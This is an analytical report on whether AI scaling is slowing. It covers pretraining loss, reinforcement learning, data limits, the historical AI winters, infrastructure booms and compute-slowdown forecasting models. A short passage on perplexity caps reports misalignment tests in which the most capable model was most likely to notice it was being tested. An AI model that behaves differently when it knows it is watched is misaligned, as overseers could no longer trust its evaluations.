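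In late 2024, news reports began to claim that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. By early 2025 the idea had reached policy research, where *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as it "may be hitting a wall". The news reports rarely distinguished the claim that loss had stopped falling as the formula predicts from the claim that lower loss had stopped making products better.

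GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, tested the second claim. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The table gives its loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scores come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), and from 凤凰网's longer account of that article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

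| OpenAI model | Release | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so the extra scale improved the model as expected. But it came out two months after o1, which scored higher still with a much cheaper base model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

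At roughly ten points per tenfold increase in training compute, 4.2-fold annual growth would add about 6 points a year and 2.5-fold growth about 4. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained 14. The match with the first estimate is partly luck, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute and better methods also contributed to the 6. Like IQ points, the index's points are not equal units of ability.

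GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5, so it didn't test a larger scale. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, which You estimated would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. Judging by OpenAI's published losses, thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals, which some observers attributed to xAI's weaker methods.

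Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss, measured on a separate scale, stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to February 2025 and had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from benchmark scores that more than eight months of progress took place in two months. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it was much larger.

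Google also attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026.

Compute alone can't explain OpenAI's recent progress, however. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and had a loss about 0.034 lower. If that step removed 30% of the reducible loss, GPT-4's reducible loss was about 0.11, and no amount of compute with the same methods and data would have brought the total loss below about 0.80. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. The estimate is rough, partly because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Still, better data and model designs must account for much of the improvement. OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute, and says AI's own contributions account for only a small part of the progress.

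Anthropic has provided stronger evidence in the same direction. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's index, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones, and it didn't say which Claude models exceeded 10^26.

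Kaplan thinks a developer could now stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. If he is right, a delay to the largest cluster would slow progress much less than an equal cut in a lab's total R&D compute.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

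In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This hardly changes the model's loss on ordinary text. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

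These gains took unusually little extra compute at first. Suppose a lab uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which was typical until 2024. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the model's total training compute by 9%, and the second raises it by 82%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. For this reason, Epoch AI's researchers warned in 2025 that post-training compute couldn't keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year.

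Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI risk, argued in 2025 that the returns to reinforcement learning are also poor. He based this on charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a difficult school mathematics contest, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A lab would therefore need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. The jump from o1 to o3 also fits a modest return. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3, apparently for reinforcement learning, and the capability score rose by 6.5 points, compared with about 10 for GPT-4.5's tenfold larger pretraining.

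The developer or user pays for longer thinking again with every answer. Thinking 100 times longer takes 100 times as many tokens, at a time when memory limits how many tokens the world's chips can produce. Ord has since argued that the hourly cost of running some agents is approaching that of human workers. The counterargument is that prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen by something like 90% a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two years, so steep costs delay the use of an ability more than its discovery.

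How far reinforcement learning can go also depends on whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave models multiple attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but models without this training overtook them somewhere between eight and 400 attempts, which suggests they already had the ability. These were small academic runs, however. Dwarkesh, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, describes reinforcement learning as an expensive way to generate good training data. A model may need hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, and experts have to write the tasks and examples for each skill. On that account, progress depends on buying compute and human expertise for each field.

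Ord's argument implied that progress would slow once reinforcement learning grew as large as pretraining. No slowdown had appeared in the benchmark indices by late 2026. The timing suggests that labs avoided it by finding new gains in pretraining, not that his estimate of the returns was wrong.

### Running short of text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a lab can always get more text of the same quality. The disclosed training sets of two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, contain 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the main public archive of the web, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it duplicated or useless. Labs can also train on the same text more than once. Up to about five passes work nearly as well as new text, and up to 15 still help somewhat, although the experiments that found this used sets of under a trillion tokens.

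Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, use up the text faster because each part sees less of the data. In experiments in early 2025, a model with one in eight parameters active trained best on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of its parameters. With one in 32 active, it trained best on six times as many. The table starts from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta measured for the dense Llama 3, and assumes that a lab has 40 trillion good tokens and uses each five times.

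| Parameters active for each token | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens wanted for a run of 8×10^26 FLOP | Tokens wanted for 2×10^29 FLOP | Largest run the text can feed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 73 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 6×10^27 |
| One in eight | 120 | 130 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2×10^27 |
| One in 32 | 240 | 180 trillion | 2,800 trillion | 1×10^27 |

A sparse run the size of GPT-6 Astra's is therefore already close to the limit, and the run projected for 2030 would need 6 to 14 times more text than the lab has, even after repeating it. Sparse models also get about three or six times more out of each FLOP, which makes the shortage less damaging. They reach the limit with less compute but are no worse at that point, where a sparse run of 10^27 FLOP is about as good as a dense one of 6×10^27.

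Running out of text doesn't stop progress at once, because a lab can put all its extra compute into a larger model. By the Chinchilla formula, the first tenfold increase in compute with no new data removes 25% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. The next removes 15%, and the one after that 8%. Two tenfold increases would take a lab from 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP, which is most of the growth expected by 2030. The slowdown would be greater if labs have already used the best text, since the formula treats all tokens as equal, and smaller if video or synthetic text can replace some of the missing data.

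### The sceptics

Few serious critics now deny that making models larger improves them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped to establish scaling, has described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). While training runs were small, scaling was the safest use of money. Now another hundredfold increase would cost so much that a lab needs better ideas to justify it. Models also still learn far less from each example than people do. Dwarkesh estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

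Anthropic's disclosure supports Sutskever on the value of research, since models trained on less than half of GPT-4.5's compute have far surpassed it. But those improvements came from pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, the method he considered nearly exhausted, and didn't require a new kind of model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that language models can't reach human-level AI through scale alone. He may be right, but his view is little help in predicting the next few years, because nobody has proposed a test that would show when the method has stopped producing gains.

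Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for work on running models at low precision, argued in December 2025 that scaling would stay useful for one or two more years. He reasoned that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, while chips are reaching physical limits on how efficiently they can move data. In his view, GPUs stopped improving much per dollar around 2018, apart from one-time gains such as lower-precision numbers. Precision can't be lowered much further, but compute per dollar still rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, and spending has grown faster still. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it's too early to call him wrong.

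The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding at any time, and that language models remain unreliable because they lack an explicit model of the world. He recommends combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Agents that solve open mathematical problems are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models can't reason. But many of these agents check their work with code and proof checkers, which is close to the combination he recommends.

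Naam's point about reliability has better support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in messy real work. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts had implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks that reinforcement learning trains best. If extra compute goes mainly into reinforcement learning, benchmark scores will overstate how much it improves models at other tasks.

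### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support his proposal that labs agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor models well enough. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks within a year or two, whereas loss has remained informative since GPT-2. A lab can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

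He listed four weaknesses himself. Labs use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses gains made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The last weakness affects forecasts because, as models approach that floor, a smaller fall in loss will represent a larger gain in ability. Microsoft showed that the comparison problem can be solved by testing its own MAI-2 Base on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and splitting the text into tokens in the same way. It reported 0.819. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also said that labs' scores are not directly comparable in general, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

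In his December reply, Kaplan accepted loss as a research tool but rejected it as the main limit. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was much more capable. A lab could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends training, because customers don't choose a model for its low loss. To make a benchmark score look worse, the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie.

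He also expects that a cap would push labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, its smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice it was being tested. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it built much of its recent lead on runs that a compute threshold wouldn't catch. But since June it has asked lawmakers to lower that threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP.

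The dispute has not settled why OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 while the capability indices have not sped up to match. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. On 5 December, METR researchers offered another explanation, that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's usual work.

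## The historical record: AI winters, overbuilding and failed predictions of a wall

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. Scaling laws can't forecast one, because a winter starts when funders stop paying. Histories usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987, and sceptics often cite them as precedents for how the present boom will end.

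### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funders before the rest of AI did. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded about a decade of research, mostly on translating Russian scientific text into English. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated translation as a service the government was buying, and assessed whether computers could provide it better, faster or more cheaply than people.

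*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) describes the committee's comparison of machine and human translation. Readers took about twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation, so a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Correcting the output by hand didn't help. An Air Force unit that did so took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors needed at least 65. About 500 translators in the Washington area were looking for work, and the government had no unfilled posts for them.

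The committee estimated that machine translation research had cost "some $20 million" over ten years, in a chapter reproduced in the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and linguistics research that had little to do with translation. After the report, the US federal government provided no substantial funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

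That went further than the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had intended. He recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the government had been spending on translation research. He wanted the money concentrated in four or five large centres because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The collapse was also less sudden than is usually told. Georgetown University's project, the best known, had received nothing since 1963, and a group at the University of Texas kept going until 1975.

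### The Lighthill report and the disputed first winter

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI. He spent two months on it, and the council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He criticised the research that was supposed to unite them, which he called "Building Robots", and doubted that AI was a single field.

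Lighthill's technical argument was about compute. AI programs of the time mostly searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are ten billion ten-step sequences, and a computer 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead. He concluded that this "combinatorial explosion" quickly cancelled any gain from better computers. Programs did well only when programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem.

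Lighthill's survey was less independent than it appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him preliminary guidance. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh and had the most to lose, responded by defending his group's work and arguing for more money, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). British funders nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

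In the United States, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates the main law to 1969, although other accounts emphasise a 1973 law aimed at ARPA, the department's research agency (later DARPA). ARPA also committed $3 million a year for five years to speech recognition, starting in 1971. One system came close to the goals and may have met them, but ARPA and the researchers had never agreed how to test it, and the agency dropped the planned second phase. Even so, according to the National Research Council, funding for the three leading university labs did not "diminish much", though their sponsors wanted more reports and more practical results.

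Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, that AI kept growing through the supposed winter of the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year, during what should have been the worst period. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books. Haigh thinks the story of a winter spread mainly through online summaries, especially Wikipedia, and that it reflects the memories of a few elite labs whose staff went on to write the histories.

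Joining a society takes little effort, though, and membership doesn't show how much money researchers had. Haigh concedes that the elite labs may have suffered. The evidence supports a severe cut in Britain, a long one in American machine translation, and tighter conditions at a few American labs, but not a general collapse.

### Expert systems and the winter after 1987

The next downturn, which nobody seriously disputes, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out the parts for each customer's order. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in AI (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*).

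Governments also invested in AI. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers designed for logical reasoning, and spent ¥54.15 billion on it over ten years, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to about $417 million. Fear of Japan helped DARPA win money from Congress for Strategic Computing, a programme that started in 1983 and cost about $1 billion over a decade. Its yearly budget was due to rise from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985, according to a trade-press article reposted in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News* (Newman, 1984). DARPA promised the Army robotic vehicles, the Navy battle-management software and the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology).

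In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case for the next five years in which autonomous vehicles failed, the Japanese government gave up on computing and every AI start-up went under. He considered it unlikely, but much of it came true, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024).

Customers were the first to abandon expert systems. Writing the rules was the expensive part of building them, and the rules kept changing. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff just to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. The systems also failed on cases slightly outside their rules. Many handled only a small part of a professional's job, so even a good one saved little. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis.

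The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed for the language of most AI programs, collapsed in 1987. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers and could improve them faster, so their machines could soon do the same work at lower cost. DARPA gave up its flagship land vehicle at the end of that year. Japan's Fifth Generation project was completed, but Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research and was not meant to make Japan more competitive.

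DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the most instructive case for forecasting scaling, because it also bet on compute. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50–100 rules a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, and expected faster parallel computers to make this possible. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review that draws on Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, the computers arrived on schedule or better, but the expert systems didn't scale. Nobody could write and organise that many rules, so the extra compute was of no use.

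DART, a logistics planner from the programme, reportedly saved the Defense Department more during the 1991 Gulf War than the whole programme had cost. By Haigh's count, the slump in interest in AI lasted two decades, and by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak.

### Then and now

| | Around 1970 | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Machines that could do any human job by 1985 | Programs that replace scarce experts, and robotic army vehicles | Agents that do most skilled work, including AI research |
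| Money | About $2 million a year for machine translation, $3 million for speech | About $1 billion a year from companies | About $770 billion a year of capital spending by five hyperscalers |
| What fell short | Search in realistic problems, cost of usable translation | Cost of writing and maintaining rules | Reliability on messy real work, compared with benchmarks |
| Who stopped paying | Government agencies | Corporate customers, then DARPA | Some bond and share buyers, so far |

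The promise in the first column comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who in 1960 expected it to be fulfilled in "much less than 25 years". Overpromising is what the three periods most clearly have in common.

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was vulnerable: it was concentrated in a few labs, it needed expensive computers, and it had no product that could attract other sponsors. The first two still apply to the frontier labs, but the third no longer does, since OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell over $100 billion of AI a year at recent rates. An agency chief could once end machine translation research with one decision, and no single buyer has that power over AI today. However, five companies account for most of the construction, and the same stock market influences all of them.

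AI is also much more widely used than expert systems were. Senator cites a survey in which 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, and a study from an MIT project which found 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failing. Both can be true, because staff can find a chatbot useful even when the official project to redesign their department fails. Official expert-system projects had similar problems, but staff had no equivalent of the chatbot.

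The strongest contrast with past AI winters is that most larger training runs have still produced a better model, though with shrinking gains. In the search programs that Lighthill criticised, ten times more compute added one more step of planning. In the 1980s, the product didn't improve even though compute did. A forecaster worried about another winter of that kind should therefore watch whether larger runs stop improving products, and the models of 2026 are evidence that they haven't.

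### Railways and fibre

Growing use didn't protect investors in earlier infrastructure booms. In 1846 the British Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway, when the country had roughly 2,500. Investors paid a small deposit on each share, often a tenth of its price, and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. As construction began, companies demanded the money from thousands of shareholders at once, just as a credit crisis hit in 1847, and many shareholders had to sell. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned about a third of the authorised lines.

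Railway traffic rose throughout. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, and Britain went on using most of it for a century. The boom was also much larger than today's relative to the economy, as railway construction peaked at roughly 7% of national income, compared with about 2.4% of American GDP for the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026.

American telecom companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Many believed a claim, associated with the carrier WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, measured the traffic and found it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By 2002 carriers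 were using only a few per cent of the fibre, and the price of bandwidth had collapsed.

WorldCom and its rival Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002, and American telecom investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. Global Crossing had owed about $12 billion. A Singaporean company got control of its worldwide network for $250 million, and another carrier bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt. Streaming and cloud companies later used much of the spare fibre.

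The world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing much faster than raw compute, just as extra colours of light made the capacity of fibre-optic networks grow faster than the amount of fibre. This could produce a glut if demand slowed. But a glut should lower prices, and CoreWeave was still raising its prices in 2026.

The larger difference is that railway track and fibre last for decades, while AI chips earn money for perhaps three to seven years. A bust in 2027 would leave buildings and power connections that a later boom could use, but about two-thirds of the money would have gone into computing equipment that would be obsolete by the early 2030s.

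Compute would still grow in the meantime. World capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so buyers added 1.6 times the stock they started with. If they then halved their spending, as telecom companies did, and held it there while compute per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year, ignoring retired chips. A tenfold increase would take six years instead of 2.4. A surviving lab might grow faster than that for a while by buying cheap chips from bankrupt owners.

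### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

Forecasters have also wrongly predicted that scaling was about to slow. In January 2022 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, which argued that the growth in training compute could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". The paper started from the fact that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012. It expected a slowdown because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused data congestion between processors. The researchers thought it "almost certain" that companies couldn't manage all three problems well enough to keep up the pace.

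When the forecast was made, the data appeared to show a slowdown. In the 20 months after GPT-3, the largest published models used at most a few times its compute. GPT-4, released 14 months after the forecast, used 68 times GPT-3's compute. Record training compute rises in jumps, so a year or two without a large increase is weak evidence about the trend.

CSET was right that growth in training compute would slow. It fell from about 5.7-fold a year, the rate implied by the 600,000-fold rise, to 4.2-fold. Had the earlier rate continued from GPT-3, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4 did. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, it would have used 1×10^29 FLOP, about 200 times as much as Grok 4. But CSET's researchers wrongly expected the field to turn away from ever more compute towards better algorithms and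 specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and advised policymakers to plan for that.

All three obstacles CSET identified were real, and labs still face them, but CSET underestimated how much money would go into overcoming them. ChatGPT appeared ten months after the forecast, and the revenue that followed justified training runs that would have looked absurdly expensive in early 2022. Suppliers then expanded, and TSMC increased its advanced packaging capacity about fivefold in two years. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a 2020 paper by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, had similarly argued that progress along existing lines was economically and technically unsustainable. Costs did rise steeply, but companies were willing to pay them.

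Later forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of American power supply already looks too low, and the reports later that year that pretraining had stalled looked wrong by early 2026. In each case, forecasters had good reason to expect difficulty but underestimated the response to it.

Some predicted walls have been real, however. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to reach 10 GHz within about a decade. Heat prevented this, and in 2004 the company cancelled a 4 GHz chip. Total computing speed kept rising because designers put more processors on each chip, but the limit immediately affected programs that needed a single fast processor. The limit on how long a training run can last is similar, since labs can get past it by buying more chips.

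### Can anyone state a base rate?

A base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases, is a useful starting point for a forecast. In *Broken Promises* (2018), an essay for Technology's Stories, Garvey says that AI booms "have always been followed by busts". The essay covers two booms, and if Haigh is right about the 1970s, only one of them ended in a general bust.

Even so, the record allows a rough estimate of the chance of a new AI winter. On the usual dates, AI boomed from 1956 to 1974, from 1980 to 1987 and from 2012 until now. Two busts in 39 boom years is a rate of about 5% a year, which implies a 19% chance of a new winter by the end of 2030. On Haigh's account, there was one bust in 45 boom years, which lowers the chance to about 9%.

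These percentages are imprecise because they rest on only two events. A 90% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 1% to 16%, so the chance by 2030 could be between 4% and 48%. The calculation also assumes that a boom is equally likely to end in any year, whatever its size or revenue.

The number of AI winters depends on the source. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major winters and several smaller episodes, including the failure of machine translation in 1966 and the abandonment of neural networks in 1970. Counting the smaller episodes would raise the rate several times over. The 2014 copy ends the later major winter in 1993, a 2024 copy extends it to 2000, and Haigh's version lasts even longer.

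Adding railways and telecoms to the AI winters enlarges the sample but makes it more biased, because writers choose those examples for their crashes. They rarely cite cloud data centres, where spending grew for more than a decade before ChatGPT without a comparable bust. The failed predictions of a wall are biased in the opposite direction, because a forecast that compute will keep growing attracts little attention when it comes true.

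The historical cases are more useful for judging timing and mechanism. Senator distinguishes booms that end in disillusionment, booms that deflate slowly as people learn what the technology is good for, and booms whose promises come true. He puts the internet in the last group, although its investors went through a crash first. AI could also fulfil its promises after a crash. A forecast should therefore give separate probabilities to a financial bust and to a long loss of interest in AI. Judging by the history, a bust is fairly likely at some point, and it would slow compute growth for several years. The only clear precedent for a long loss of interest involved a product that more compute did not improve.

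## Models that turn a compute slowdown into a capability forecast

A financial bust or a memory shortage would slow the growth of compute. To estimate how long this would delay a given AI capability, a forecaster needs a formula that links compute growth to the capability's arrival date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived the most explicit one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

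### METR's time-horizon record

The forecasting models predict AI time horizons, which METR measures. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and rates each task by how long it takes skilled people. For each AI model, it then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

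An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon is not the length of time an agent works alone. The last column of the table follows from the landmarks that Lee (2026) lists in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
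|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2024, but how much faster is uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had few tasks left that could set an upper limit. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5, it would have been 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, just inside that interval.

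Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models' judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Forecasts of time horizons therefore apply only to well-specified work.

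### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods, so doubling A helps as much as doubling C. They leave the form of the function F open. To describe how methods improve, they borrow an equation from the economics of research:

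dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a lab spends on experiments. The constant λ sets how strongly research speeds up as E grows, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate becomes constant once A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and A then grows at λ/β times the rate of E. As long as compute grows as quickly as it has, A takes only months to reach this constant rate.

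The researchers then assume that training and experimental compute grow in step, which gives their main result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. The horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, also halves that of the horizon.

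Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and assume λ/β is about 0.95. With those values, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods didn't change. Ten times as much R&D compute would make it 7.7 times as long once methods had caught up.

A tenfold longer horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if each doubling takes seven months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the same gain takes about 47 months.

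### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute should lie on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against compute. Models built with other methods should lie on a parallel line. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also measured horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

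They fitted a single slope to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that would have reached each model's loss. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

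The test covers only two families and bears only on γ. It provides no evidence that better methods need more experimental compute, which accounts for about half of the growth in the researchers' formula.

The levelling-off could also be real. Letting γ fall as compute rises improved the fit to 97.2% and made the forecast delays much longer. A one-week horizon was forecast to arrive seven years late instead of two. If returns diminish in this way, the main forecast understates the effect of a slowdown.

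### 2033 instead of 2029

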